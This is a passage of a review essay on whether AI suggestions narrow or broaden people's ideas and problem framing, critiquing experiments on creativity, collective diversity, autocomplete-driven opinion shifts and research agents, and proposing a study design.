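Accepting a suggestion can raise each person's chance of success while lowering the group's. Suppose ten epidemiologists are investigating the same rise in asthma, which has a single cause, and each has time to test one hypothesis. Each has a different idea with a 5% chance of being right, and the assistant offers all of them another idea with a 20% chance. Anyone who switches quadruples their chance of success. But if all ten switch, the chance that somebody finds the cause falls from 50% to 20%. The group's best chance is 65%, if one person takes the suggestion and nine keep their own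 ideas.

This conflict arises because one discovery is enough for everyone, as is often true in science. There would be no conflict if ten doctors were each treating a different patient, since all of them should use the better idea. Researchers who compete for credit have some reason to avoid a hypothesis that many others are pursuing, but only if they know that others have received the same suggestion.

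### Predictions about AI suggestions

All three mechanisms imply that a suggestion narrows the search more if it comes early. An epidemiologist who has already written down damp housing can't lose that idea to a later suggestion, and she has a starting point of her own. Perttula and Liikkanen describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which half the participants saw examples at the start and half after 20 minutes. The first group covered fewer categories of solution, though perhaps only because some of the easy answers were already among the examples.

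A longer list of suggestions from an assistant should make each user's ideas more varied, but still leave the group's ideas less varied than if everyone had started from their own. Suppose that in the toy model everyone receives the same four widely spaced suggestions and takes one step from each. Each person then considers eight hypotheses, more than twice as many as before. The ten people together consider about 12, which is more than with one suggestion but far fewer than the 34 they would consider if they started from their own widely spaced ideas.

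The suggestions also need to differ from one another. In *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2002) found that people who saw ideas from many categories produced more diverse ideas than a control group, while people who saw many ideas from only a few categories produced more ideas within each category. Five variations on traffic fumes should therefore lead to a deep, narrow search. That search may still be productive, since the 2010 review found that exploring a category deeply made ideas more original.

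A suggestion's effect should also depend on how far it is from the obvious. The theories allow a remote suggestion to broaden a person's thinking, even if an obvious one narrows it. Suppose someone starts at place 0 on the line and the right answer is at place 12, too far to reach in four steps. If an assistant suggests the hypothesis at place 10, the chance of reaching the answer in four steps rises from zero to 6 in 16. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* makes a similar case from computer simulations of memory, in which exchanging ideas can lead a group to ideas that its members would be less likely to have alone.

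The theories can differ on how expertise affects fixation. Luo and Toubia argue that knowledgeable people are more prone to it because their knowledge acts as a mental set. They expected other people's ideas to help knowledgeable consumers less than they help other consumers, and experiments with more than 6,000 participants supported this prediction. They recommend letting knowledgeable people produce a few ideas before showing them anyone else's. The sampling model could predict the opposite if experts take more steps in the same time, and so could the stopping rule if experts expect more from further thought. The chess results fit these two accounts better, since stronger players were less prone to fixation.

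Collective diversity should fall most when everyone receives the same suggestion. In the toy model, giving each of the ten people a different suggestion, spaced ten places apart, would restore the group's total to 34. Asking an assistant in ten separate conversations may not produce suggestions this spread out, because AI systems' proposals tend to cluster.

Other changes to an experiment could help to show which mechanism is at work:

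| Change | Memory search | Hypothesis sampling | Economical stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poor suggestion replaces a good one | It can still block other ideas | People consider more alternatives | People search for longer |
| A better answer earns a larger reward | Blocked ideas may stay blocked | People take more steps, so the start matters less | People search for longer |
| The suggestion disappears from view | People recover if it had only disrupted their strategy | Little change, because the search has already started there | Little change, because people remember that they have an adequate answer |

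The sampling and stopping theories could both be true, since sampling concerns where people look and stopping concerns how long they keep looking. Experimenters could distinguish them by paying people to continue after they would have stopped. If sampling in small steps is the main constraint, the epidemiologist's extra hypotheses should be close to traffic fumes, such as brake dust. If she had stopped only because the first answer was adequate, she should be about as likely to propose damp housing as she would have been without the suggestion.

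## Experiments on AI suggestions and the ideas people produce

Chatbots and image generators supply examples on request, so researchers could use them to repeat the classic fixation experiments. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues did this in May 2023 with 60 people who had some visual design experience. Participants had 20 minutes to sketch as many different ideas as possible for the avatar of a kind, caring and intelligent chatbot. They all saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 features that raters later looked for in the sketches. Twenty people worked without aid, twenty could use Google Image Search, and twenty could use Midjourney V4, which generates pictures from a written prompt.

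The paper gives its results on a statistical scale that makes them hard to picture. If differences between individual people and sketches are ignored, they convert to features like this:

features repeated per sketch = 14 × Φ(−0.71 + effect of the aid)

Φ converts a score on the model's scale into a proportion. The effect is 0 with no aid, 0.27 with image search and 0.32 with Midjourney, so a typical sketch repeated about 3.3, 4.6 and 4.9 of the 14 features, respectively.

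Midjourney therefore added about one and a half features, but image search added nearly as many. The difference, about a quarter of a feature, is well within the margin of error. The experiment is good evidence that looking for pictures made people's ideas more like the example, but only weak evidence that AI pictures did so more than ordinary ones.

The paper also concludes that people with AI produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas, but its data support this only weakly. The Midjourney group drew 92 of the 277 sketches, almost exactly the number expected for a group its size. In the statistical model, the probability that AI reduced the number of sketches was 76%, and the probability that it reduced their variety was 86%. Originality fell by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Image search appeared to reduce both the number and variety of sketches more than Midjourney did.

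### From the example to the AI's output

The prompts may explain why people sketched robots. Of the 117 prompts people typed, 44% contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "intelligent", and 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". Of the 468 images Midjourney returned, 206 showed humanoid robots much like the example. Sketches tended to share more features with the example when the latest images before them did too (a rank correlation of 0.56). This doesn't prove that the images caused the resemblance, because someone already set on a robot would both ask for robots and draw them.

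Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also noticed that some people moved away from the example but then fixated on the images Midjourney gave them. They call this fixation displacement. One participant typed "goddess", a prompt unrelated to robots, and drew three similar sketches of a woman's face that closely followed the AI's images. The sketches got low fixation scores because a woman's face shares little with a robot beyond eyes, ears and a mouth, so someone relying on the scores alone would wrongly conclude that AI had prevented fixation.

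To detect displacement, researchers also have to compare people's work with the AI's output. Ge and Hou (2025) made this comparison in *The effects of generative AI model type and visual stimuli type*, a study of 84 design students. The students had to convey a vast army using a single warrior and horse from China's Terracotta Army, and worked with images from either ChatGPT-4o or Midjourney. Expert judges rated the ChatGPT group's ideas as more original than the Midjourney group's (3.7 against 2.8 on a seven-point scale), but also as repeating more of the AI's images (3.8 against 3.0). People can evidently copy more and still produce less ordinary ideas, as they did with uncommon examples in the older design studies. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether either tool was better or worse than none.

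### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, measured the quality of stories and how similar they were to one another. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote unaided, some could request one three-sentence story idea from the language model GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

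Access to one AI idea raised the stories' novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. Usefulness ratings, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book, rose by 3.7% and 9.0% respectively. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a test that asks for ten words as different from each other as possible. Writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly between the groups.

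The stories also became more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, the average story scored 0.87 points higher than unaided stories for similarity to others in its group when writers had one AI idea available, and 0.72 points higher when they had five. Unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these differences were 11% and 9% of that range. Stories by people who used AI were also about 5% more similar to an AI idea than unaided stories were to an AI idea on the same topic.

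All the stories were eight sentences long, so text length is unlikely to explain the result, though some of the similarity could come from phrases that writers borrowed along with a plot. Offering five ideas made little difference to how similar the stories were, perhaps because writers who could request five requested only 2.55 on average. Doshi and Hauser compare the outcome to a social dilemma because each writer does better by using AI, but readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories.

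### When AI ideas add variety

A larger experiment found the opposite for collective diversity. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,414 answers from 844 people, who were asked for creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Before answering, people ranked example ideas. In the control condition, these were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT. Each answer then became an example for the next people in a chain of 20.

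In the control condition, ideas grew more alike as the chain went on. With many AI examples included, collective diversity was higher on average and did not decline along the chain. Including only a few AI examples had little effect. The originality of individual ideas, scored by a language model trained on human ratings, did not change in any condition.

The two experiments probably disagree largely because they had different comparison groups. Doshi and Hauser compared AI users with people who wrote alone. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw only one another's ideas and were already converging. AI suggestions can make a group's ideas less varied than independent work would, yet more varied than they would be if members kept borrowing from each other. Everyone in Ashkinaze and colleagues' larger experiment saw examples, so it can't show whether the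 AI ideas brought diversity back to the level of independent work.

Another explanation, from Ashkinaze and colleagues, is that their participants saw AI ideas only in passing. Doshi and Hauser's writers could ask for an idea before they started and build a whole story on it. The tasks and models also differed, so the cause isn't settled. A researcher working alone with a chatbot is closer to the story writers, while a laboratory whose members have discussed the same three hypotheses for months is closer to the chains.

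AI ideas don't always help a real group, though. In *When AI Joins the Brainstorm* (La Scala, Berney and colleagues, 2025), 96 students brainstormed for a course project, some with an AI "peer" that posted its own ideas to the group's board. The AI's ideas were more original than the students' (0.64 against 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1). But when ideas appeared on the board immediately, students with the AI peer proposed fewer of their own. When ideas appeared only between rounds, students proposed as many as they did without the AI. Those ideas were slightly less original, but the difference could be due to chance.

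La Scala and colleagues suspect that the live ideas interrupted people's thinking and that, in the rounds, some students left the work to a capable partner. Students still rated the tool more highly when it included the AI. The analysis treats students as independent although they worked in 23 groups, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The analysis also doesn't measure how similar the ideas were to one another.

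### Nine people and one toy castle

*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) provides the most striking example of convergence. It reanalyzes experiments in which Lee and Chung asked people to think of gifts, toys and new uses for household items. Lee and Chung had found that ChatGPT made individual ideas more creative. The reanalysis examines how much the ideas overlapped.

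One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, where Meincke and Terwiesch work, reports that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with other ideas. Nine people independently named their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle". HR Dive reports that the ideas of people without ChatGPT were all distinct, and that ChatGPT narrowed the set of ideas across five experiments.

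Nine people are very unlikely to have come up with that name on their own, so the rate of unprompted use, which complicates other fixation studies, is close to zero here. The result is still weak evidence about fixation, because each person submitted only one idea, which doesn't show how widely they searched.

Meincke, quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, explains that the ideas "all come from the same underlying distribution". People in separate conversations draw on the same AI model, much like the ten researchers in the toy model who all start from one place. How strongly their ideas converge depends on the AI model. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, a later paper by a team that includes all three researchers, found that newer models produce more diverse product ideas than older ones, but still less diverse ideas than people do.

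Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that people who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts, but in the avatar experiment, image search led to almost as much copying as Midjourney did. These results are compatible because uniqueness and copying are different measures. People who have just seen a robot may well search for robots, and so repeat more of the example. People who search the web for toys without seeing an example first will find different pages from one another and produce different ideas.

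### More ideas tried, one idea kept

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, published in *Information Systems Research*, reports two design experiments. In the first, 192 students designed a poster to promote a rural county in China. In the second, 120 professional designers made an advertisement for a local agricultural product. Both experiments had an ideation stage, in which people sketched preliminary concepts, and an implementation stage, in which they turned one concept into a finished design. People had an AI image generator for ideation only, implementation only, both or neither.

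During ideation, AI raised the novelty ratings of the students' ideas by 76%, and design students gained about as much as students of other subjects. Among the professionals, AI raised novelty ratings by about 2.7 points on a seven-point scale. Part of the gain may come from how polished the pictures looked, since judges compared AI-generated pictures with quick sketches. In the student experiment, ratings of visual complexity rose even more than ratings of novelty.

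The paper concludes that AI reduced fixation at this stage. Its most direct evidence is that people tried more ideas with AI. Professionals averaged 3.67 ideas with it and 1.85 without it. But they carried only about one idea into the next stage either way. Some of the extra ideas presumably came from the AI, and generating a picture and moving on could count as trying an idea. The paper also doesn't report how much the designs resembled the AI's pictures or one another, so its experiments can't rule out fixation displacement or convergence.

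In the implementation stage, AI did not significantly increase experts' creativity. When experts had AI only at this stage, they took about 15 minutes longer and made more revisions. The paper attributes this to "expertise fixation", meaning experts' attachment to their own working methods, and treats the revisions as a sign of it. But a skilled designer would also make more revisions if the AI's output needed fixing.

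Some professionals had the AI for ideation but not for implementation, and there is no sign that losing it hurt their work. They improved their designs less during implementation than professionals who never had the AI, but so did those who kept it throughout, by almost the same amount. Both groups had started implementation with much higher ratings than the group without AI, and both finished about 1.6 points ahead of it on novelty. However, the professionals who lost the AI were finishing an idea they already had, which is easier than finding a new one without help.

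### Asking for an idea or help with one

In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) recorded the different ways people used ChatGPT in an experiment at Ca' Foscari University of Venice. They asked 360 people to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could make something simply by thinking. Of these, 212 had access to ChatGPT and could use it however they liked. Four independent raters scored each text for creativity from 1 to 10.

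Access to ChatGPT raised scores by about 0.3 points. People who used it scored about 0.4 points higher than those without access, while people who had access but ignored it did no better than those without. Scores were highest at around eight messages and fell beyond that. People chose how much to use ChatGPT, so the comparisons based on use may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. For example, frequent users of AI and people with fewer books at home relied on it more.

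Atzori and colleagues used a language model to separate requests for an idea from requests to improve one. Between 39% and 48% of people with access to ChatGPT, depending on how the experiment paid them, asked for an idea at least once. The final texts of those who asked overlapped more with ChatGPT's output, by about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. After accounting for this overlap, they found that asking for an idea had no clear effect of its own on creativity. They conclude that AI mainly helps people develop and express ideas.

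That conclusion goes further than the method allows. If ChatGPT suggests a machine that turns noise into rain and someone writes about it, the shared idea will make the two texts overlap, so removing the effect of overlap also removes much of the effect of the idea. A person who asks ChatGPT to polish their own idea will also end up with overlapping text, without having copied an idea.

The source of an idea may affect how creative the resulting text is. Atzori and colleagues discuss an experiment by Zhu and Zou in which texts were less creative when the AI had introduced more of their keywords. The Venice experiment did not measure whether the texts became more alike.

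### Quality and diversity across studies

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants in a meta-analysis that covers work up to May 2025. They express each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

| Comparison | g | Approximate meaning, if scores follow a bell curve |
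|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI alone against people alone | −0.05 | No significant difference |
| Creativity of people with AI against people without | 0.27 | The average person with AI outscores 61% of people without |
| Diversity of ideas from people with AI against people without | −0.86 | The average diversity score with AI is below 80% of scores without |

The effect size for the loss of diversity is about three times the one for the gain in creativity, but that doesn't mean the loss matters three times as much. Similarity scores often vary little, so a small shift can produce a large g, as it did with the stories. A g of −0.86 also can't be converted into the share of its ideas that a group loses.

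The diversity estimate also draws on fewer than half of the 28 studies. Holzner and colleagues included the large experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues only in the comparison between AI and people, so the −0.86 does not reflect its finding that AI examples increased diversity. Leaving it out can be justified because its control group did not work unaided. The estimate therefore applies to people who would otherwise work alone, and may not hold for groups that already share ideas.

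Another limit is that many of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are several generations behind current models, so the size of the effect today is much less certain than its direction. The direction seems fairly secure for people who would otherwise work alone, because the effect appears in several tasks and has an obvious cause, which is that people are using the same model.

### Problems settled before the AI arrived

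These experiments are good evidence that people adopt AI suggestions and that this can make their ideas more alike. They provide much less evidence about how people frame problems because, as in the older experiments, the problem was already defined.

| Experiment | Settled beforehand | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues | A chatbot needs a kind, caring avatar | What the avatar looks like |
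| Doshi and Hauser | A short story for young readers on a set topic | Plot and characters |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | An everyday object needs a new use | Which use |
| Meincke and colleagues, toy task | A toy must use a brick and a fan | Which toy |
| *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* | A county or product needs promoting with a design | Theme, style and layout |
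| La Scala and colleagues | Each group's own problem statement | Ways to address it |
| Atzori and colleagues | Something to create by thought alone | What to create, and for what purpose |

La Scala and colleagues came close to testing problem formulation, since their students chose a challenge and defined it themselves. But each group submitted its problem statement before the session, and the AI's instructions included it. All the AI's ideas were therefore based on the group's definition, so if a group had misjudged its problem, even original ideas would have addressed the wrong one.

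The Venice task gave people the most freedom. They could create a cure for a disease, a quieter city or a talking cat, which imply different views of what is worth creating. The researchers scored the texts for creativity and for overlap with ChatGPT's words, but did not record which purposes people considered.

People can reframe a problem to some extent even when the brief is fixed, but the usual scores can miss this. One participant in the avatar experiment read the description of a kind and loving chatbot and thought of family. The participant typed "family", "mom" and "Mom - young" into Midjourney, then drew a woman's face. Most people had treated the avatar as a picture of a machine, but this participant treated it as a picture of a relationship. The sketch received a variety score of zero because it was the participant's only one.

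## Experiments on AI assistance and how people frame a problem

In August 2024, Shin and colleagues ran an experiment that asked people to produce frames for a problem instead of solutions. They recruited 456 people with design experience through two crowdsourcing platforms and gave each person one of three social problems, about ageing, misbehaviour or conflicting preferences. In the third problem, the staff of an office traditionally eat lunch together, but their number has grown and they can no longer agree on a restaurant. They now argue for too long or eat separately.

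Participants wrote their frames in a fixed form, "if the problem of X is approached as if Y", followed by a direction for solutions. One approached choosing a lunch spot as a game, with points for trying new places. Another approached it as taking turns, which led to a schedule. Raters found both frames useful but only the game novel.

The researchers assigned people at random to work without AI or with the language model GPT-4o in one of three ways:

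| Condition | Help available | People analysed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 62 | 23 minutes |
| AI-generated frames | A button that produced new frames on request | 72 | 22 minutes |
| Structured process | AI output for each of nine steps | 88 | 28 minutes |
| Free conversation | ChatGPT, used however they liked | 58 | 21 minutes |

In the structured process, GPT-4o first listed the apparent problems, the solutions that had failed and the people involved. It then took the role of each person and named five things only that person would care about. Finally, it reduced these concerns to ten needs and turned each need into a frame.

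Each participant submitted two frames and picked a favourite. Fifteen participants who had done well on a quiz about reframing then rated the 280 favourites for novelty and usefulness, without knowing which condition each came from. Neither rating differed significantly between people who used AI and people who didn't, or among the four conditions.

Of the 218 people who used AI, 93 reported difficulty building on its output. The most common complaint, from 31 people, was that its ideas were not novel. One participant thought the AI missed why lunch mattered to the staff, including the need to keep it casual.

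### What the ratings leave out

This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o did not greatly improve the frame people liked best. It doesn't show whether the AI fixated anyone, because the researchers did not measure how many different frames people considered. Someone who weighed ten frames and someone who thought of only one would get the same score if their favourites were equally good. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that asking people for their best frames may have encouraged them to discard weak ones instead of considering a wider range.

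The ratings don't measure whether people converged on similar frames either. Raters compared each frame with the original description of the problem, so if everyone in one condition had proposed the lunch game, every copy could still have scored well for novelty. Counting the distinct kinds of frame in each condition would measure convergence better.

The experiment could also have missed a modest effect on quality. It had enough people to detect a medium effect, about half a standard deviation, 95% of the time. But Holzner and colleagues' meta-analysis estimated the average creativity gain from AI at only 0.27 standard deviations. With 62 people in one group and 218 in the other, a gain that size would reach statistical significance slightly less than half the time. Each frame also had only about two ratings, which adds noise.

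Another weakness is that the researchers removed 176 people after assigning them to conditions. Some had failed attention checks, used the wrong format or spent less than ten minutes on the task, which could happen in any condition. But the researchers also removed people in the AI conditions who had not used the AI, while people in the group without AI who would have ignored an assistant stayed in the data. Removing the non-users made AI look worse than it was if they were confident designers, or better if they were careless. If the four groups started out equal in size, the free conversation group lost about half its members and the structured process group lost less than a quarter.

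The paper also concludes that AI widens the gap between experts and novices, whom it classified by quiz score. Among people who used AI, experts' frames were 12.5% more novel than novices' (p = 0.01), while the gap among people who worked without AI was not significant. However, the group without AI had only 18 experts and 44 novices, so a gap as large as the one among AI users would have reached significance there only about 30% of the time. To show that AI widened the gap, researchers would need to compare the two gaps directly.

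### Autocomplete and people's opinions

People also receive suggestions they didn't ask for, such as the phrases some writing programs offer mid-sentence. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI assistant was biased towards one side were twice as likely to argue for that side.

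Jakesch later co-authored two further experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 with Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University as first author. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second could press the tab key to accept phrases of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

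The second experiment had 1,097 participants, whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 generated the suggestions, which leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic.

In both experiments, people's opinions moved towards the suggestions. In the first, those who used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. This also happened among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. The fixed list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete. In the second experiment, the opinions of the group without AI did not shift.

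Most people did not notice the influence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

This is strong evidence that AI suggestions can change people's opinions without their noticing, but it is only indirect evidence about framing. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI proposed that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The suggestion contains a position, but it also frames the death penalty as a constitutional question instead of one about deterrence or wrongful convictions. The survey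 recorded only the position, and someone could move half a point towards abolition after considering more arguments than before, or stop thinking about deterrence without changing their opinion.

The experiments were not designed to identify what caused the shift, and whether it involved any narrowing depends on the cause. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. Neither process requires them to consider fewer sides of the issue. A third possibility is that the suggested arguments came to mind more easily afterwards, which would be closer to fixation. Counting the distinct considerations in the essays would help show whether this happened.

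The comparison with the fixed list suggests that classic fixation experiments, which showed people an example once, may underestimate the influence of an assistant that makes suggestions throughout a task. But the researchers deliberately biased their assistant's suggestions, and an ordinary assistant may not push everyone in the same direction.

A warning might help even less with framing than it did with opinions, because a person who knows only that an assistant's frame is too narrow still has to think of what is missing. If they know that the assistant favours testing, they can at least try to lean the other way.

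### Evidence that AI adds perspectives

Designers use AI while they are still defining a problem. In the design study in *How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025), participants sent 31 of their 64 ChatGPT prompts at that stage. Some of this help adds detail to a problem without reframing it. For instance, one participant learned the age range of children who use a baby chair.

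The idea that AI could help people recast a problem appeared soon after the tools did. Rafner, Zana and colleagues (2023), in *Picture This*, considered image generators as a resource for "problem construction". *When humans and large language models collaborate problem-finding illuminates* (2025) proposed a framework for finding problems with a language model and illustrated it with case studies, which cannot show what problems people would have found without the model.

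Users often say that AI helps. In *SuperSkillsStack* (2026), a study of design education, one group of students reported that reviewing several AI-generated versions helped them identify their "core intention". Another group found the suggestions generic but useful as something to agree or disagree with. This benefit is plausible, since a generic frame can prompt people to explain what it gets wrong. But the peanut-sheller experiment showed that such reports are weak evidence.

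In Lin (2026), *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation*, 32 design students in Taiwan each completed the same brief twice, once with AI tools for text and images and once without. The task was to design a temple-inspired product for young adults, and students spent the first 20 minutes of each hour-long session framing the problem. Three experts rated the AI-assisted work higher for problem framing but lower for innovation and for the proposed solution strategies.

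So AI may improve how well people state a problem while making their solutions less original. However, the ratings do not measure how many frames each student considered, and a polished statement of an obvious frame might score well. The order of the sessions was also not random, because the first 16 students on the list worked without AI first and the other 16 worked with it first. Both sessions used the same brief, so students could carry ideas from one into the next.

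Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, came closer to counting frames. In this pilot study, 29 people advised a company that had not fully told its customers about a product defect. Three coders, who did not know who had used AI, counted the distinct perspectives in each response, such as the legal, technical or customer's view. People who had to use AI averaged 2.30 perspectives. People who could not use it averaged 0.87, as did a third group that was free to use AI but mostly seems not to have. Most people in all three groups recommended disclosure.

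This is weak evidence against fixation. Choi recruited the three groups separately instead of assigning people at random, and the group required to use AI had only nine people. The unaided scores are also oddly low, given that the questions explicitly asked about stakeholders, risks and alternative perspectives. The coders counted only perspectives that people stated outright, so the scores may partly reflect the AI's tendency to label considerations as "legal" or "regulatory". The nine people could also all have listed the same perspectives, which would be convergence.

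### Explanations for the same puzzle

In a larger experiment, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*) measured how much people's explanations varied across a group. They asked people for creative hypotheses about four puzzles, such as why stars might be disappearing from the night sky one by one. People's answers included a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy and an artist erasing an illusion. Three sample answers from an AI model all involved dark matter, which was a sheet in one, a swarm of organisms in another and a living wave in the third.

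In a follow-up study with GPT-5.4, people could accept or decline the AI's help. The effect on the group depended on what the AI contributed:

| AI's contribution | Share of people who accepted | Collective diversity (unaided people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, from which the person wrote a hypothesis | 67% | 1.05 |
| A draft, which the person edited | 53% | 0.94 |
| A finished answer, which the person copied | 50% | 0.84 |

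Collective diversity fell when people adopted the AI's text, but not when they received ideas from the AI and wrote their own answers. In the second case diversity rose to 1.05, which is too small a rise to mean much. Still, in the main experiment, which used a different model, diversity was also slightly higher than among unaided people when everyone wrote hypotheses from AI ideas. In a story-writing task, having everyone write from AI ideas slightly reduced diversity.

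The share of people who use AI matters as well. If that share is *x*, the diversity of the whole group is:

collective diversity = (1 − x)² × diversity among unaided people + x² × diversity among AI users + 2x(1 − x) × average difference between an unaided person and an AI user

Suppose these three quantities are 1, 0.9 and 1.1. If half the group uses AI, its diversity is 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.55 = 1.025, compared with 1 if nobody does. If everyone uses AI, it falls to 0.9. A new tool could therefore make a field's explanations more varied at first and less varied once most people had adopted it.

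These results are more relevant to convergence than to fixation, because they come from comparing only final answers. The puzzles also required creative hypotheses, whereas a researcher usually wants the true one.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies counts the frames people consider before and after receiving suggestions. An experiment that did could settle much of the disagreement, and researchers have already tried several of its parts.

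*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared people's initial product ideas with the versions they refined with AI. The ideas moved further from the group's average starting idea when the AI asked questions (+0.07), but closer when it made suggestions (−0.03) or led the work (−0.09). A similar experiment on framing would give people a situation such as the office lunches without stating the problem. They would list every frame they could think of, receive AI suggestions or continue alone, and then list every frame they now thought worth considering.

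Writing down a frame in the first list may protect it from later suggestions. Mor Naaman, a member of the autocomplete team, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI for a similar reason. Half of each group should therefore skip the first list. Comparing the two halves would show how much protection the list gives.

One group should receive suggestions from people, since any suggestion might narrow someone's thinking. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes a study that could serve as a model, in which 202 students in Germany worked with another person, Google or ChatGPT. But a live partner differs from a chatbot in many ways. Written suggestions from earlier participants would allow a closer comparison if they matched the AI's in number, length and quality and had no label showing their source. In both the human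 and AI groups, half the participants should see the same suggestions and half should each see different ones. Otherwise, the effect of everyone seeing the same suggestions could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Coders who did not know the conditions would then sort all the frames into distinct kinds, after someone had put them into the same plain wording. The main measure would be:

new frames of one's own = kinds of frame on the second list that were neither on the first list nor among the suggestions

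The count should leave out the same suggested frames for people who never saw them, to avoid the lopsided comparison in the houseplant experiment.

If people could converse with the AI, coders would also need to establish where each frame came from. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted research in information theory, classifies research problems as human-formulated, AI-refined or AI-originated. It does not count a problem as AI-originated if the AI only restated a person's problem or produced a close variant of it.

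The analysis should include everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they used the suggestions. Detecting a difference of 0.27 standard deviations between two groups 90% of the time would take about 290 people in each. Different results would support different claims:

| Result, compared with people who received no suggestions | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Fewer new frames of their own after both AI and human suggestions | Suggestions narrow framing, whatever their source |
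| Fewer new frames of their own after AI suggestions only | Something about AI suggestions narrows framing |
| As many new frames per person, but fewer distinct frames across the group | Convergence without a narrower search by individuals |
| More new frames of their own | Suggestions broaden framing |

Counting frames would not show whether the missing ones mattered. To test that, researchers could include in the description a clue to a cause that is not among the suggestions. For example, the lunches might have started to break up the same month the company moved one team to another floor. As in the chess experiments, the researchers would know that a better answer was available and could compare how many people in each group found it.

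## Experiments with working researchers

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, crowdworkers or designers, usually working on a problem someone else had set. Researchers choose their own questions, know the earlier work on them and may spend years on one. This could make them harder to influence, because they already have alternatives in mind, or easier, if a suggestion tailored to their work looks like something they would have thought of anyway.

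### Research agents at three levels of control

In *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 54 researchers an AI system for developing research proposals. Forty were PhD students, and the rest were postdoctoral fellows, professors or research scientists. Each researcher typed in keywords, and the system proposed short "seed ideas" to choose from. It then reviewed the literature, wrote research goals and a study plan, and criticised its own draft.

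The participants worked for 35 to 40 minutes on new ideas in their own fields. The experimenters randomly assigned them to one of three levels of control:

| Stage | Low control | Medium control | Intensive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed ideas | Researcher enters keywords, then chooses and edits ideas | Same as low | Same as low |
| Literature | AI selects papers | Researcher can select papers | Same as medium |
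| Goals and study plan | AI writes them | Researcher can request changes to a section | Researcher can also edit the text directly |
| Critique | AI carries it out | Researcher sets the criteria and picks improvements | Researcher can also answer the critique and rewrite the improvements |

Researchers generated similar numbers of seed ideas and proposals at all three levels of control. The experiment didn't test whether more control affects problem formulation, because the question takes shape at the seed idea stage, where everyone had the same control. Nobody worked without AI, so the study also can't show whether the system made researchers consider more questions or fewer.

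Liu and colleagues logged what participants did and asked them how well the system had supported their creativity, how much effort they had made and whose work the proposal was. These measures don't show in what direction the research questions changed or how much they varied. For example, low-control users asked for about six more full proposals than intensive-control users did, but they may have been exploring more questions or trying to get a satisfactory version of one.

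The interviews are more relevant because they found that researchers put less effort into thinking of ideas and more into verifying the system's. Someone who spends the session checking whether a proposed study would work has less time to ask whether it is the right study. This could lead to fixation, but the researchers might also have used the time they saved on drafting to think about alternatives later.

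The study was also small, with fewer than the 160 participants it needed, by its own calculation, to detect a medium-sized difference between the three groups. All the participants already used language models in their research, so the results provide little evidence about researchers who avoid AI because they worry about its influence.

### Feedback on finished papers

A much larger field experiment tested whether researchers act on comments from AI. A language model wrote feedback on more than 31,000 preprints (papers posted publicly, usually before a journal has accepted them) in 150 fields, and the experimenters sent this feedback to more than 45,000 researchers. Those who received it were 12.55% more likely to revise their papers than those in a control group.

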